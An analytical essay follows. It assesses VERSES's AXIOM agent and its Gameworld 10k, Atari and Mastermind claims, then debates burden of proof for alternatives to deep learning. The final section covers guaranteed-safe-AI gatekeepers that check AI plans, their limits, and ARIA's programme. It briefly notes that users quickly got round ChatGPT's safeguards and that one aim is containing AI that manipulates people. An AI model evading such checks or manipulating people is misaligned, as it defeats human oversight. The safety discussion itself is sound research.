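Information gain measures how much the agent's beliefs would change if it carried out the plan. Suppose the agent expects 0.5 points and no information gain from one plan, and 0.4 points and an information gain of 2 from another. If information gain has a weight of 0.1 and we ignore the small discount for later steps, the plans' values are 0.5 and 0.6, so the agent tries the second. Once it knows what happens there, the information gain might fall to 0.5 and the value to 0.45, and the agent would then prefer the first plan. Some neural agents also get a bonus for exploring, so this kind of curiosity is not unique to active inference.

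### Four mixture models

A mixture model describes data as a set of clusters, each with a centre and a spread. The agent in *AXIOM* (Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues, 2025) combines four mixture models.

The slot model groups pixels into objects. It treats each pixel as five numbers, three for colour and two for position, and each object as a cluster of such points. It assigns each pixel to the cluster that explains it best. The identity model then sorts the objects into types by colour and size, so that whatever the agent learns about one falling rock applies to all of them.

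The transition model holds a library of linear motion rules that all objects share. For a ball that falls 4 pixels in each step, the rule is

next height = height − 4

After a bounce, the ball follows a different rule, such as next height = height + 4. Several straight pieces can approximate a curved path.

The recurrent model determines which motion rule applies. Each of its clusters represents a type of situation and records an object's position, speed and type, the type and distance of the nearest other object, the player's action, the reward, and the motion rule that followed. The model finds the clusters most similar to the current situation and uses them to predict the likely motion and reward at the next step. In a game like Breakout, one cluster might record that a ball touching the paddle starts to rise.

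All four models grow during play. When a new observation arrives, the program calculates how well each existing cluster explains it. If every score is below a threshold, the program creates a new cluster at that observation. It learns from each frame in a single pass with simple formulas, so it doesn't need gradient descent or stored frames to retrain on.

If the recurrent model only grew, it would accumulate many isolated facts. Suppose the agent misses a ball at the left, middle and right of the screen's bottom edge, and loses a point each time. That could create three clusters, none of which covers the gaps between them. Every 500 steps, the program tries merging pairs of similar clusters in the recurrent model. It keeps a merger if the predictions of rewards and motion rules are at least as good as before, and otherwise undoes it. The three misses can then become one cluster along the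 whole edge, which amounts to a general rule that the agent loses a point when it lets the ball through.

To plan, AXIOM simulates 512 action sequences of up to 32 steps, scores them with the formula above, and takes the first action of the best one. Its clusters have colours, positions and rewards, so a person can draw them on the screen. Heins and colleagues did this for their version of Breakout, and the picture showed that AXIOM expected to lose points along the bottom edge.

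### Ten games, 10,000 steps

Heins and colleagues tested AXIOM on Gameworld 10k, a set of ten games that they made with the help of a language model. The limit of 10,000 steps is equivalent to about 12 minutes of human play. An agent usually gains one point for a success and loses one for a failure.

The comparison agents were BBF and Google DeepMind's DreamerV3. BBF learns the value of each action directly and had reached human-level scores on Atari games after about two hours of play. DreamerV3 learns a neural model of its environment and trains inside that model. The table shows the average total reward over the 10,000 steps and its standard deviation across ten runs with different seeds.

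| Game | Task | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | Fly between pipes | −90 ± 19 | −90 ± 5 | −114 ± 20 |
| Bounce | Play a form of Pong | 27 ± 13 | −1 ± 15 | 14 ± 16 |
| Cross | Cross a busy road | −68 ± 36 | −48 ± 7 | −27 ± 8 |
| Drive | Avoid other cars | −49 ± 4 | −37 ± 6 | −45 ± 6 |
| Explode | Catch falling bombs | 180 ± 30 | 101 ± 13 | 35 ± 59 |
| Fruits | Catch fruit, avoid rocks | 182 ± 21 | 86 ± 15 | 60 ± 7 |
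| Gold | Collect coins, avoid dogs | 190 ± 18 | −26 ± 12 | −21 ± 10 |
| Hunt | Collect items, avoid obstacles | 206 ± 20 | 4 ± 12 | 6 ± 9 |
| Impact | Play a form of Breakout | 189 ± 45 | 122 ± 20 | 168 ± 83 |
| Jump | Jump over obstacles | −55 ± 9 | −96 ± 17 | −55 ± 17 |

AXIOM's leads on Explode, Fruits, Gold and Hunt are far too large to be chance. On Gold and Hunt, the neural agents had learned almost nothing useful by the end, while AXIOM was steadily collecting points. AXIOM's lead over DreamerV3 on Impact could easily be chance, because DreamerV3's runs varied so much.

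AXIOM came last on Cross and Drive in Heins and colleagues' table, which contradicts their statement that its average reward was "higher, or on par" in every game. On Drive it was 12 points behind BBF, when chance would typically shift the gap between two averages of ten runs by about 2 points. On Cross it was 41 points behind DreamerV3, when chance would typically shift the gap by about 12.

Against each rival, AXIOM won seven games, lost two and tied one. A sign test on the nine decided games gives p = 0.18, so the win count does not establish that AXIOM would win most new games of this kind.

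### Which parts of AXIOM mattered

Heins and colleagues also tested AXIOM with parts removed. Without merging, its score fell from 190 to 45 on Gold and from 206 to 48 on Hunt. In these games the player moves freely in two dimensions, and an agent that cannot generalise from one place to another has to learn each part of the screen separately.

Removing the information gain term from AXIOM raised the average score on eight of the ten games. This term distinguishes active inference from ordinary planning with a learned model, so the results do not support the claim that active inference made AXIOM successful. Heins and colleagues expect the term to matter more in games where rewards are hard to find.

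In the game Cross, seeking information lowered AXIOM's score. The full version kept walking into cars because collisions were informative at first. Without the information gain, AXIOM stopped trying to cross after a few collisions and scored −7. A player who never steps onto the road loses no points, so doing nothing would score about zero and beat all three agents. Total reward over the whole run includes the points lost while exploring, so a low score on Cross does not necessarily mean that an agent learned less about the game.

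The version without information gain had a higher average score than both rivals on nine of the ten games. But reporting it as the real AXIOM would be a form of leakage, because nobody would have known to choose that version before seeing the scores.

AXIOM showed no clear advantage in robustness either. Halfway through a run, the researchers changed the colours or the shapes of all the objects. New shapes did little harm to any of the agents. New colours often lowered AXIOM's scores until it had relearned the objects, and DreamerV3 sometimes had a similar dip, while BBF appeared unaffected. BBF had learned less by that point, so its scores may have had less room to fall. In some games, Heins and colleagues removed AXIOM's dip by setting it to ignore colour when identifying objects. This is a real benefit of AXIOM's design, because such a repair is possible only when people know which numbers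 in a model stand for colour.

### Were the neural agents at their best?

The two neural agents ran mostly with their published settings, which their developers had chosen for other tests. Heins and colleagues changed how BBF combined successive frames and how often DreamerV3 trained, but they report no search for the best settings on Gameworld. AXIOM used one set of settings for all ten games, which is a fairer test than tuning it for each game. But its developers also made the games, and they report no separate games on which they chose those settings.

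The image sizes also differed. AXIOM received the full frame of 210 by 160 pixels, while the neural agents received frames shrunk to 84 by 84 or 96 by 96, as in their published versions. Shrinking may have blurred small objects.

DreamerV3 ran with 420 million parameters, while AXIOM had 0.3 to 1.6 million. Danijar Hafner and colleagues, who developed DreamerV3, found that larger versions need less data to learn, so its size probably did not lower its scores. But the size made DreamerV3 slow, and the company's claim that AXIOM is about 440 times smaller is based on it. Compared with the version of DreamerV3 that has about 12 million parameters, AXIOM would be about 13 times smaller.

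In longer runs, BBF had matched AXIOM's 10,000-step performance on Hunt by 100,000 steps. On Gold, both neural agents learned to play but levelled off below AXIOM. DreamerV3 made no measurable progress on Hunt in 100,000 steps, although the same method can learn to collect diamonds in Minecraft. This suggests that its settings or the shrunken images did not suit the game, and a fair comparison would have required looking for the cause.

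A comparison limited to 10,000 steps covers the early part of the learning curve, where correct built-in assumptions help most. It is a legitimate test of sample efficiency, but it cannot show which agent would play better after longer training.

DreamerV3 was also not the strongest neural agent available in 2025. *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL* (Dedieu, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) reports results for a neural agent on Craftax-classic, a two-dimensional survival game that other groups use. After a million steps, the agent reached 69.66 per cent of the maximum reward, compared with 53.2 per cent for DreamerV3 and 65.0 per cent for people.

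### The validation and the "39 times faster" claim

On 2 June 2025 VERSES (2025) announced that its "digital brain", AXIOM, had beaten Google's top AI at what the headline called an Atari challenge, though none of the ten games is an Atari game. According to the press release, AXIOM played up to 60 per cent better than DreamerV3 and learned 39 times faster, in a benchmark validated by a third party.

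VERSES's *Mastering Gameworld 10k in Minutes with the AXIOM ‘Digital Brain’* (2025) explains how the company calculated the figure of 39. The company scored every game on a scale from 0 for random play to 1 for optimal play, counted 0.5 as competent, and compared how much time on a graphics chip each agent needed to reach that score.

| | DreamerV3 | AXIOM | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps to competence | 24,207 | 3,175 | 7.6 |
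| Chip time to competence | 6.23 hours | 0.16 hours | 39 |
| Implied time per step | 927 ms | 181 ms | 5.1 |
| Time per step measured in the validation | 1,027 ms | 475 ms | 2.2 |

The factor of 39 is therefore the product of 7.6 times fewer steps and about 5 times less time per step. The figure of 181 milliseconds per step agrees with the AXIOM paper's statement that a run of 10,000 steps takes about half an hour. But the paper's table of step times lists about 550 milliseconds for the planning settings used in the main test. With the step times from the validation, the factor falls from 39 to about 16.

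AXIOM's computational advantage also depends on which system it is compared with. VERSES reports that BBF needed only 3.6 times as much chip time as AXIOM, and BBF was faster per step. The estimated cost of making DreamerV3 competent also varied widely, averaging $25.54 with a standard deviation of $40.08.

Soothsayer Analytics, a data science consultancy, published the validation as an independent report, *Verses' AXIOM* (Deshpande, Chauhan and Agrawal, 2025). The title page lists Varun Agrawal as a research assistant at VERSES, but the press release places Agrawal at Soothsayer. One of the two must be wrong, and when a company uses a validation in its publicity, it should be clear who employs the people who did it.

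Deshpande and colleagues ran AXIOM and DreamerV3 ten times on each game but did not run BBF. Their averages and standard deviations for AXIOM on Bounce, Explode and Gold are identical to those in the original paper, so they probably ran the same code with the same seeds. This confirms that the code produces the published scores, but it does not test whether the games were a fair choice.

Their DreamerV3 scored higher than AXIOM on three games: −29 against −67 on Cross, −39 against −49 on Drive, and 204 against 188 on Impact. They call the leads on Drive and Impact marginal and within 1 per cent, although 204 is about 9 per cent more than 188. AXIOM was ahead on Impact in the original paper, so rerunning DreamerV3 was enough to reverse the order on that game.

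They also counted the steps each agent needed to reach a fixed level of play. With one low threshold for all the games, the average was almost the same, at 2,063 steps for AXIOM and 2,067 for DreamerV3. They also set a separate threshold for each game, which was higher than the common one on seven of the ten games and slightly lower on the other three. DreamerV3 reached its threshold in only three of ten runs on Gold and four of ten on each of Fruits and Hunt. AXIOM learned those games faster, but how much faster depends on the threshold.

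### Why VERSES did not use Atari games

In a blog post with the same title as its *AXIOM* paper, VERSES explains why it made new games. Researchers cannot easily change the colours or physics of an Atari game to see how an agent adapts. Some Atari games also have quirks that have little to do with learning about objects. In Kaboom!, the penalty for missing a bomb arrives long after the miss, and in Pong the ball periodically disappears.

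These are good reasons to design games for studying an agent, but they don't make the games a fair way to compare agents. Explode is a copy of Kaboom! with an immediate penalty, so VERSES removed a difficulty that its own agent could not easily handle and that neural agents learn to handle. The other design rules match AXIOM's assumptions just as closely.

| How VERSES made the games | What AXIOM assumes |
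|---|---|
| Every object is a shape of one colour | An object is a cluster of pixels with one colour |
| Objects move in straight lines that can change abruptly | Motion switches between linear rules |
| Objects affect each other only on contact or at short range | Only the nearest object matters |
| Points arrive in the same step as the event that earns them | Each type of situation has its own immediate reward |

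In its post, VERSES attributes AXIOM's success to the match between its assumptions and the way the games work. Heins and colleagues name these hand-made assumptions as the main limitation of their work. They hope to develop methods that discover such assumptions from data, which they think would make the approach suitable for Atari and Minecraft. On this reading, AXIOM shows that an agent with correct assumptions can learn from very little data, much as Bayesian Program Learning did with handwritten characters.

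VERSES claimed more than that in its publicity. In a 2024 research roadmap, the company said other scientists had asked to see active inference tested against deep learning on industry-standard benchmarks, and called the request fair. It promised results by the end of that year on Atari 100k, a shared test of 26 games with 100,000 steps each. In June 2025 it added a note to the roadmap saying it had done "as promised", and listed Gameworld 10k among the achievements.

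### Atari and Mastermind

The list also included an earlier Atari result. In January 2025, VERSES's *Achieving Human-Level Atari Gameplay with Object-Centric Priors and Active Inference* proposed a 10,000-step variant of the Atari test that excluded games with very rare rewards or long storylines. The article gives scores only for Pong, where the company's agent beat IRIS, a neural agent built on a transformer, and played almost perfectly in its best runs. The article acknowledges that the results varied with the random seed, and VERSES described the work as unfinished. The Deep Dive's *Verses AI Genius Platform Outperforms Leading Algorithms In Atari 10K Challenge* adds that the agent also played Boxing and Freeway, and that it had 350,000 parameters against 8 million for IRIS.

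A result on one game out of 26 is weak evidence about performance on the whole benchmark, and IRIS was a weak baseline. By then, BBF had roughly doubled IRIS's typical score, relative to human players, on the full set of games. Even so, VERSES (2025) claimed in the title of its press release that its agent had outperformed leading algorithms at a "Major Industry Benchmark", while the text described preliminary results on the company's own variant of the benchmark.

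VERSES also compared Genius, its commercial product, with language models at Mastermind. In this game, one player chooses a hidden row of coloured pegs and the other tries to guess it, learning after each attempt how many pegs have the right colour in the right place and how many have the right colour in the wrong place.

According to Best of AI's *VERSES Genius™ Outperforms OpenAI Model in Code-Breaking Challenge, “Mastermind”* (2024), Genius solved all 100 games for an estimated total of $0.05, while OpenAI's o1-preview solved 71 per cent for $263. VERSES's *Genius Outperforms DeepSeek R1 in Code-Breaking Challenge, Mastermind* reports that Genius again solved all 100 games and DeepSeek R1 solved 45 per cent within ten guesses. VERSES says Genius was 245 times faster, but the average times it gives, 3.1 seconds for Genius and 5 minutes 34 seconds for R1, imply that it was about 108 times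 faster.

The right baseline for Mastermind is a method the computer scientist Donald Knuth published in 1977, which solves the standard game in five guesses or fewer. The standard game has four pegs and six colours, so there are 6⁴ = 1,296 possible codes. At each turn the program works out, for every possible guess, how many codes could remain after the least helpful reply, and it picks the guess that makes this number smallest. A first guess of two pegs in one colour and two in another leaves at most 256 codes, and four more guesses are always enough. A laptop does the whole calculation in a fraction of a second.

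Solving every game in ten guesses is therefore no achievement for a specialised program. To improve on existing programs, Genius would have to need fewer guesses than Knuth's method, which averages about 4.5, or handle versions of the game that Knuth's method cannot. The comparison shows that two language models of that time reasoned unreliably when they had to work through the clues in words, but not that active inference was the remedy, since a short conventional program would also have beaten them.

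### Separating objects from neural networks

In the Gameworld comparison, AXIOM differed from BBF and DreamerV3 in two ways. It uses no neural network, and it has a built-in concept of objects, which the other two have to learn. Either difference could explain AXIOM's lead.

Testing a neural agent with built-in objects would help to separate the effect of AXIOM's objects from the effect of its way of learning. *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* describes OC-STORM, which gives a neural world model information about the objects in a scene after a person has marked them in a few frames. Heins and colleagues discuss OC-STORM but did not test it. If it learned Gold and Hunt as quickly as AXIOM, AXIOM's advantage would be due to its objects. If it still needed many times more steps, the case for AXIOM's way of learning would be much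 stronger.

Another test would change the games, which VERSES released as open-source Python code so that researchers could alter them. Anyone could delay the points by fifty steps, draw the objects in several colours or let three of them interact at once, and record how quickly AXIOM's lead shrinks as each assumption fails. Games designed by other people, such as the hidden ones in ARC-AGI-3, would be an even better test. AXIOM would face strong competition there, since the best language models scored below 1 per cent at its launch in March 2026 but above 80 per cent by December.

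## Who has to prove what, and to what standard?

Anyone can now test AXIOM on harder games, but it is less obvious whether the work should fall to VERSES, which says its agent outperforms deep learning, or to the researchers who doubt it. Some people place the burden of proof on the newcomer, some on whoever makes a claim, and others on the maker of any black box that helps to decide serious matters.

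The most defensible general rule is that whoever makes a claim should support it with evidence in proportion to the claim. Past challengers to deep learning have a poor record, which is a reason to ask for stronger evidence. When the stakes are high, there is reason to ask for evidence even from organisations that claim nothing.

### The burden on the challenger

The argument for putting the burden of proof on the challenger is that many methods announced as replacements for an established one turn out to be no better, as happened with neural recommenders and neural solvers for fluid flow. Readers should start out doubtful, and a successful test should change their minds less if a method that is no better could easily have passed it.

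Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, makes this exact:

chance that a challenger is better, given a pass = p × t / (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of challengers that are truly better, t is the chance that a truly better challenger passes the test, and f is the chance that one that is not truly better passes. Suppose p is 1 in 50 and t is 95 per cent. On a self-made test, f might be 60 per cent, because the inventor chooses the task and runs the rival methods. On a shared test, f might be 5 per cent. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 challengers, of which 20 are truly better.

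| Evidence | Better methods that pass | Other methods that pass | Chance that a method that passed is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| One self-made test | 19 | 588 | 3% |
| One shared test | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| Two independent shared tests | 18 | 2 or 3 | 88% |

Nobody has measured these rates, so the percentages are only illustrations. A test's value depends on the ratio of t to f, which is 19 for the shared test and about 1.6 for the self-made one. An inventor would need to pass six or seven independent self-made tests to match one shared test. Tests by the same team are rarely independent, because they tend to share the same assumptions. Shared tests can also lack independence. If half of the inferior methods that passed the first shared test also passed the second, perhaps because the same data had leaked into both, two passes would give only a 42 per cent chance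 that the method is better.

The share of challengers assumed to be better at the start matters just as much. If it were 1 in 10, the chances that a challenger is truly better would be 15, 68 and 98 per cent after the three kinds of evidence. A small improvement to boosted trees by an experienced team warrants a higher starting figure than a start-up's claim to have copied the brain.

Sometimes the challenger is a neural network. Program search was the established method on the first ARC-AGI test until 2024, and boosted trees were the established method for tabular data until 2025, so in both cases the burden of proof was on neural networks. Putting the burden only on challengers also has a weakness, because the established method may never have passed a fair test itself. For example, researchers treated neural collaborative filtering as a strong baseline although well-tuned linear models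 could beat it.

### The burden on whoever makes the claim

Placing the burden on the claimant avoids this problem, because the same standard applies to both sides. Rezaee applies this standard to the claim that language models can replace specialised ones. Some evidence supports the claim, such as language models doing well when a table has only a handful of labelled examples. But where researchers have tested the claim directly, he attributes the apparent equality between the two kinds of model to extra information, leaked benchmarks or calculations done by another program.

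In one experiment Rezaee cites, Fatemi and colleagues asked a language model the same questions about the same networks of linked points, changing only the wording that described the links. Accuracy changed by 4.8 to 61.8 percentage points, depending on the task. A model that had worked out the structure of the network should give the same answer whatever the wording. Rezaee selected the studies alone, and a second reader's selections agreed only moderately with his, so another reviewer might have weighed the field somewhat differently.

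He also shows that "replace" can mean several things. A language model might match a specialised method's accuracy but not its robustness or cost. It might also write a program that runs XGBoost, which makes XGBoost easier to use but does not replace it. Claimants should therefore state which meaning they intend, so that others know what to test.

Sceptics also need evidence for their claims, such as that neural networks will never be able to reason or that only symbolic AI can be safe. Several confident predictions about the limits of deep learning have already failed. However, if the burden of proof falls only on those who make claims, an organisation can avoid it by keeping quiet. For example, a bank that rejects applicants with a secret formula may never have claimed in public that the formula is any good.

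### The burden on black boxes

Rudin argues that the makers of black boxes for high-stakes decisions should have to show that no interpretable model does as well. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, treats these decisions differently because machine learning developed on low-stakes tasks, such as reading handwriting and placing advertisements, where a single mistake does little harm. According to the paper, most users never try to build an interpretable model. One of its examples is Google's decision, during the 2018 California wildfires, to replace the US government's air quality index with a secret model from an outside company.

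The requirement cannot be met literally, because nobody can try every interpretable model. Even CORELS's proofs cover only rule lists. Rudin considers two rules. The stricter one would forbid a black box for certain decisions whenever an equally good interpretable model exists. The milder one would make organisations that introduce a black box report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem.

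The milder rule is practical, provided that the company compares its black box with strong interpretable methods, such as explainable boosting machines, and gives them the same tuning budget. Where privacy allows, the company could also release the data and let others compete, as FICO did with its loan data. The rule would affect lenders and courts more than radiologists, since interpretable models come close to boosted trees on tabular data but are not competitive on raw images.

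Delaying a better black box also does harm. Suppose a hospital sees 10,000 dangerous cases a year, and the black box misses 4 per cent of them while the best readable model misses 5 per cent. Using the readable model would mean missing 100 more cases each year. The hospital might still choose it if its doctors thought the black box probably contained a fault like the asthma rule, which the measured accuracy would not reveal. The duty to search and report is therefore reasonable for black boxes, but it does not settle which model to use.

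### Chips, money and time

Some researchers think that all these rules are unfair to new ideas. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Sara Hooker (2020) points out that an idea can win because it suits the available chips and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. Her main example is the neural network. Most of the necessary algorithms existed by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were too slow at multiplying large tables of numbers, which is most of the computation in a deep network. In the 2000s researchers found that graphics chips, designed for video games and films, did this well. In 2012 a Google project used 16,000 processor cores to recognise cats in pictures. A year later, another group solved the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

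Symbolic AI had been luckier, because LISP and Prolog, the languages AI researchers favoured until the mid-1990s, suited logical rules, and most of the special AI computers of the 1980s suited these languages. People who wanted to build neural networks had to write much more of their own software. The advantage has since passed to neural networks, and chip makers now design their products around them.

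The same mechanism works within deep learning. Hooker describes capsule networks, a type of neural network for images that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on the chips that speed up most other networks. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises a similar worry that chips optimised for transformers may lead researchers to neglect text diffusion, which writes by refining a whole passage over several rounds, even if text diffusion would be better in the long run.

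Bayes' rule shows how much this objection should count. If unsuitable chips cut a truly better method's chance of passing a shared test from 95 per cent to 30, a method that fails still has a 1.5 per cent chance of being better, down from 2 per cent before the test. With suitable chips, the same failure would have left it a 0.1 per cent chance. So failure on unsuitable hardware is hardly a reason to abandon a method, but it is no reason to believe in it either. Hooker herself accepts that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on other hardware, and the supporters of any failed idea can make the same excuse.

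The excuse is also weaker for some alternatives than for others. Boosted trees, Wu's method for geometry and the program-search system AlexNot all run on ordinary processors. Chip speed does not affect how many examples a method needs, as long as training finishes. The excuse is strongest for brain-inspired systems whose units exchange timed pulses, because ordinary chips simulate these inefficiently. Their inventors can still count the operations or measure the energy that a small prototype uses.

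*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) adds that researchers can influence hardware as well as adapt to it, by writing algorithms for chips still in development and so giving manufacturers a reason to build them. But Hooker estimates that a new generation of chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and thinks the main obstacle is funding for hardware with no immediate commercial use.

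Unequal funding affects ordinary comparisons too, since a rich laboratory can afford more tuning and larger models. A fair comparison gives each method the same budget, as the 2025 ARC-AGI contest did by limiting every team's computing power. A small team that wins under such a limit has shown that its method is better at that budget. This is useful to know, but a different method might win with a hundred times more computing power. Lack of money does not explain every missing test. Vicarious was well funded when it announced its CAPTCHA result without a paper, and many standard benchmarks cost little to run.

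A related objection is that early ideas need time. On the Numenta mailing list in 2013, Ian Danforth complained that people had attacked AI research so often that it now took "extraordinary results to make even modest claims". Jeff Hawkins thought that time was on Numenta's side. He thought the right approach to machine intelligence would eventually win recognition without hype, unlike the race between MySpace and Facebook, which either company could have won by pushing harder.

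Danforth had a point. A modest claim should need only modest evidence, and researchers who demand a record score before they will discuss an idea will miss some good ones. Hawkins's patience is harmless as long as his side promises little, but it can also keep an idea from ever being judged a failure, because its supporters can always ask for more time. Anyone who asks for patience should therefore name a result to expect by a certain date, so that others can tell whether the idea is making progress.

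### Sutton's bitter lesson

The history of AI is also an argument against alternatives that rely on built-in human knowledge. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) reviews 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that exploit computing power have proved the most effective, by a large margin. He attributes this to the falling cost of computing. He says most researchers work as if the amount of computing power were fixed, in which case adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. But in slightly more time than a typical project takes, far more computing power becomes available.

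Sutton's examples include chess, where programs based on massive search beat those built around expert understanding, and Go, where the same happened about twenty years later. The falling price of computation explains why the effect is so strong. If computing power per pound doubles every two years, a hand-built method that needs only a tenth of the computation loses that advantage in less than seven years. Sutton therefore wants designers to build in only the methods by which a system can discover things, not what people have already discovered.

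Much of the evidence on alternatives fits his argument. Neural networks caught up with Bayesian Program Learning on handwritten characters, and the human-written libraries that won the first ARC-AGI contest have lost their lead. But Nora Ammann, who runs a British research programme on AI safety, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the lesson counts against hard-coded rules of thumb, not against symbolic methods such as automated proof, which can also make use of more computing power.

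The roboticist Rodney Brooks disputes the history in *A Better Lesson*. As *The Wrong Classroom* (Bailey, 2019) summarises his objection, search and learning took a lot of human ingenuity to work at all, so their victories do not show that human knowledge is useless. For example, the inductive bias of convolutional networks comes from people, and so do the artificial tables used to train tabular foundation models. In these systems, human knowledge now shapes the learning process instead of supplying the answers.

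Another criticism is that the lesson may have limits. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that it has held for 70 years but asks which problems are similar enough to search and learning for it to apply. Hooker doubted in 2020 that larger networks would keep improving results. Part of her evidence was that an image network with 41.1 million parameters reached 80 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, while one with 21.8 million reached 78.8 per cent. Language models have improved enormously since then, partly through size and partly through better training, so her doubt now looks mistaken.

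The bitter lesson is best read as evidence about the prior probability in Bayes' rule. It lowers the chance that a challenger with a lot of hand-written knowledge will still be ahead in ten or twenty years. It is much weaker evidence about which method a hospital should buy for the next three years, or which method suits a task where data will always be scarce.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

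People who say that an alternative is "better" can mean very different things, and each meaning needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What its supporters must show | Small-scale evidence that can help |
|---|---|---|
| Better everywhere | Wins on nearly all of a large set of tasks that outsiders chose | None, since a small test can only refute it |
| Better on one kind of problem | A definition of that kind, and wins on shared tests of it against well-tuned rivals | A win on a small dataset, if the claim is about small datasets |
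| Equal but readable | Accuracy within a margin fixed in advance, and people who make good use of the model | A study in which experts find real faults by reading it |
| Equal but cheaper | Accuracy within the same kind of margin, and the full cost | One measured run of each method at equal accuracy |
| Promising | A reason why the method should work, and a next test that it could fail | A self-made test, or runs with one part removed |

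Hardly anyone can support the claim that a method is better on every task. Even a method that won on all of 60 tasks, drawn at random from those that people care about, could still lose on about 5 per cent of the others. A small experiment can never prove the claim, though it can refute it by finding a single clear loss.

A claim about one kind of problem is much easier to support than a general one. Bayesian Program Learning clearly beat neural networks at recognising new characters when both had only five background alphabets, and a test with a few hundred questions was enough to show this. AXIOM's wins support a claim that it learns faster on some games whose rules match its assumptions, but not the broader claims in VERSES's publicity.

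Showing that two models are equally accurate takes more data than many people expect, because a small test can miss a real difference. Suppose a rule list and a neural network each get 85 per cent of cases right, and exactly one of them is right on 10 per cent of cases. With 500 test cases, the true difference in accuracy could still be as large as 2.8 percentage points in either direction. Narrowing that to 1 point takes about 3,800 cases.

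Supporters of a readable model must also show that people can read it. Zachary Lipton complained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that many papers declare their models interpretable without explaining what that means. Anyone who claims a model is cheaper must count the cost of tuning and human labour. AlexNot costs very little per puzzle, but other systems solve far more puzzles, so it is not "equal but cheaper". Its low cost does support a claim that it is the better choice on a very small budget.

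The weakest claim is that a method is promising, and a test designed by its supporters is enough to support that. A 3 per cent chance that the method is a real improvement is far too low for a hospital that wants to replace a working system, but it may be enough for a funder. If a real improvement would be worth £1 million, a 3 per cent chance of one is worth about £30,000, which would justify a shared test that costs £5,000.

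Test organisers can help by limiting what they conclude from their tests. The ARC Prize foundation plans to keep publishing two scores for each model, one using ARC Prize's standard software and one using the model maker's own, and to label the conditions of each. When GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent, the foundation said that this did not prove general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike the real world.

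Responsibility for testing should depend on who can do it easily and fairly. Inventors can easily publish their code, data and settings. Independent organisers should run the tests that decide between rivals, since they have less to gain from the result. Buyers need to run the final test themselves, because it requires records that only they have.

### Weaker systems with guarantees

Some safety researchers argue that a less capable system is worth having if it comes with guarantees that people can check. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers of AI above a certain level of risk should have to prove that it is safe, as makers of aircraft and nuclear power plants do, and that tests alone cannot prove this. ChatGPT was evaluated for months, but users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. The paper also gives the example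 of bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but better engineering theory later cut the rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade.

Their design combines a world model that describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. For an electricity grid, the world model could describe how power flows, the specification could set a limit for each cable, and the verifier would reject any plan not proven safe. A neural network could still propose the plans. This resembles pairing a language model with a plan validator, but for the physical world instead of a puzzle.

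Dalrymple and colleagues argue for putting the readable part in the world model because it may be easier to write down how a situation works than to understand a system that handles it skilfully. The rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than a program that plays chess well.

However, the verifier will reject some good plans along with the bad ones. In Ammann's example, a checker could refuse any sequence whose proteins might help a virus enter a human cell, to make sure that nobody manufactures the genetic material of a dangerous virus. It would also refuse some useful gene therapies.

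Critics reply that the guarantee is only as good as the world model. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used program-testing library, says that the approach moves the problem without solving it, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. A rough bound shows how serious this is:

risk of harm ≤ risk allowed by the proof + chance that the world model is wrong in a way that matters

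If a proof limits the risk to one in a million, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the model leaves out something dangerous, we can only be assured that the total risk is below about 1 in 100. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that such gaps are normal outside software, since physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules.

Ammann answers that a world model can be vague as long as it is never wrong. It need not predict a machine's exact temperature if it correctly predicts that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees. A monitor can also check for signs that the model is failing and switch to a simple backup controller. She accepts that the method does not suit chatbots, because nobody can write a formal definition of safe conversation, and recommends it for well-understood systems such as electricity grids and supply chains.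 In a comment on her article, Hatfield-Dodds called the approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter, who broadly agreed with him, asked how anyone could build a reliable model of human psychology, since one of the stated aims was to contain AI that can manipulate people.

Another objection is that a weaker system will not displace a stronger one. Hatfield-Dodds thinks that software written as explicit rules will not outperform machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so people will keep using the stronger systems and somebody will still have to make those safe. Dalrymple and colleagues recognise this problem, which they call a "safety tax", meaning the extra cost that tempts developers to skip a precaution. They expect their approach to stay competitive because its main costs are one-off. For example, if specifications and tools cost £50 million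 to develop and each new system then costs £1 million to verify, the approach becomes cheaper than £10 million of testing per system from the sixth system on. This helps only if the verified systems are good enough for buyers to want them, or if regulators require them.

The British government has been funding a trial of these ideas through its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme, Safeguarded AI, began in 2024 with Dalrymple as director. Its aim was to show that AI could be useful under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through such a checker, or "gatekeeper". It also planned to fund specialised AI systems for the purpose.

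Progress in general AI has since overturned much of that plan. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the agency cancelled the specialised systems because commercial models would probably soon have the necessary skills. In the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann reports that £18 million has moved from that work to tools for writing and checking proofs. She also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. This supports the critics' view that a design does not spread just because it is safer.

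According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme now has £59 million and concentrates on computer security. It runs until late 2027 and is spending £22 million on eight projects that use AI to produce proofs about real software and hardware, including code on millions of Android devices. Under this plan, the strongest available models write the software and the proofs, and a small, trusted program checks the proofs. Users could then get a guarantee without accepting a weaker AI system, though the guarantee would cover the software and not the AI that wrote it.

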